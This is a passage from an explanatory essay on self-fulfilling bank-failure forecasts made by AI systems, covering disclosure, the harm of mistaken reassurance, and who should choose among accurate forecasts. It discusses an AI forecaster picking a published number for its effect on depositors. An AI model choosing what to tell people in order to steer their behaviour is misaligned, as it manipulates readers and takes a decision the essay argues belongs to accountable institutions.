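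A forecaster that says it chose a number for its effect no longer deceives readers, but saying so may also make the forecast less effective. A depositor who reads "we chose the lower number because it will keep this bank open" learns that the forecaster could also have published a higher one. Draghi could be open about wanting to save the euro because the European Central Bank could buy bonds if investors doubted him, whereas an AI forecaster has no such means of backing its forecast.

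Mistaken forecasts would also harm the people they reassured. Suppose the forecaster publishes a 5.3% chance of failure for every bank it places in the vulnerable range, but one in ten is really a weak bank with a 65% chance. Around 11% of these banks would then fail, about twice the published rate, and uninsured depositors who had stayed at the weak ones would lose money.

People may also disagree about which outcome is better. IndyMac's managers wanted more time, but closing the bank sooner might have reduced the deposit insurer's losses. In 1992 a forecast that kept the pound in the Exchange Rate Mechanism would have let the government keep its promise, but it would also have prolonged high interest rates during a recession.

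If a forecaster publishes numbers only for strong banks, depositors can work out which banks it is worried about. Refusing to forecast any individual bank would avoid this, but would leave the customers of a weak bank without warning. Warning only the central bank would give officials time to act, but anyone who learned of the warning could withdraw money or sell shares before the public knew.

### Who is responsible for the choice

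Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that predictive systems which steer the world toward particular outcomes create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers. On this view, a company whose AI helps cause a bank run can't excuse itself by pointing out that the forecast came true. Khosrowi and colleagues also note that research on fairness in algorithms has focused on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to this problem.

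Ortmann discusses Khosrowi's earlier proposal, called orthogonality, that modelers should make the same technical choices whatever outcome they prefer. Heitzig's rule would meet this standard because it does not depend on whether the forecaster wants the bank to survive. But Khosrowi also argued that building people's reactions into a model is itself a choice among social outcomes. Someone still has to decide whether to adopt Heitzig's rule, and whether to use the narrow or the even-handed version.

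Ortmann argues that once a forecast is affecting events, forecasters can only continue it, replace it or fall silent. Each option affects other people without their consent, so he concludes that some paternalism is unavoidable and therefore justified. This is a good reply to the idea that staying silent is blameless, but it does not show that the forecaster should make the decision alone. Even if the choice is unavoidable, an elected government or a central bank could make it.

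Whoever decides whether to publish, delay or withhold a forecast needs to know how it affects its readers. In *Making a Murderer* (2023), Khosrowi and van Basshuysen propose a standard called "explainability-in-context" for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Developers and users would have to explain both how the tool calculates its scores and how those scores affect what happens to defendants. For a bank forecast, the developer could disclose the other values that would also have proved accurate if published, and the rule for choosing among them. A company that offers the forecast through a chatbot would know how many depositors had seen it, but neither the company nor the developer could lend the bank money if depositors ran.
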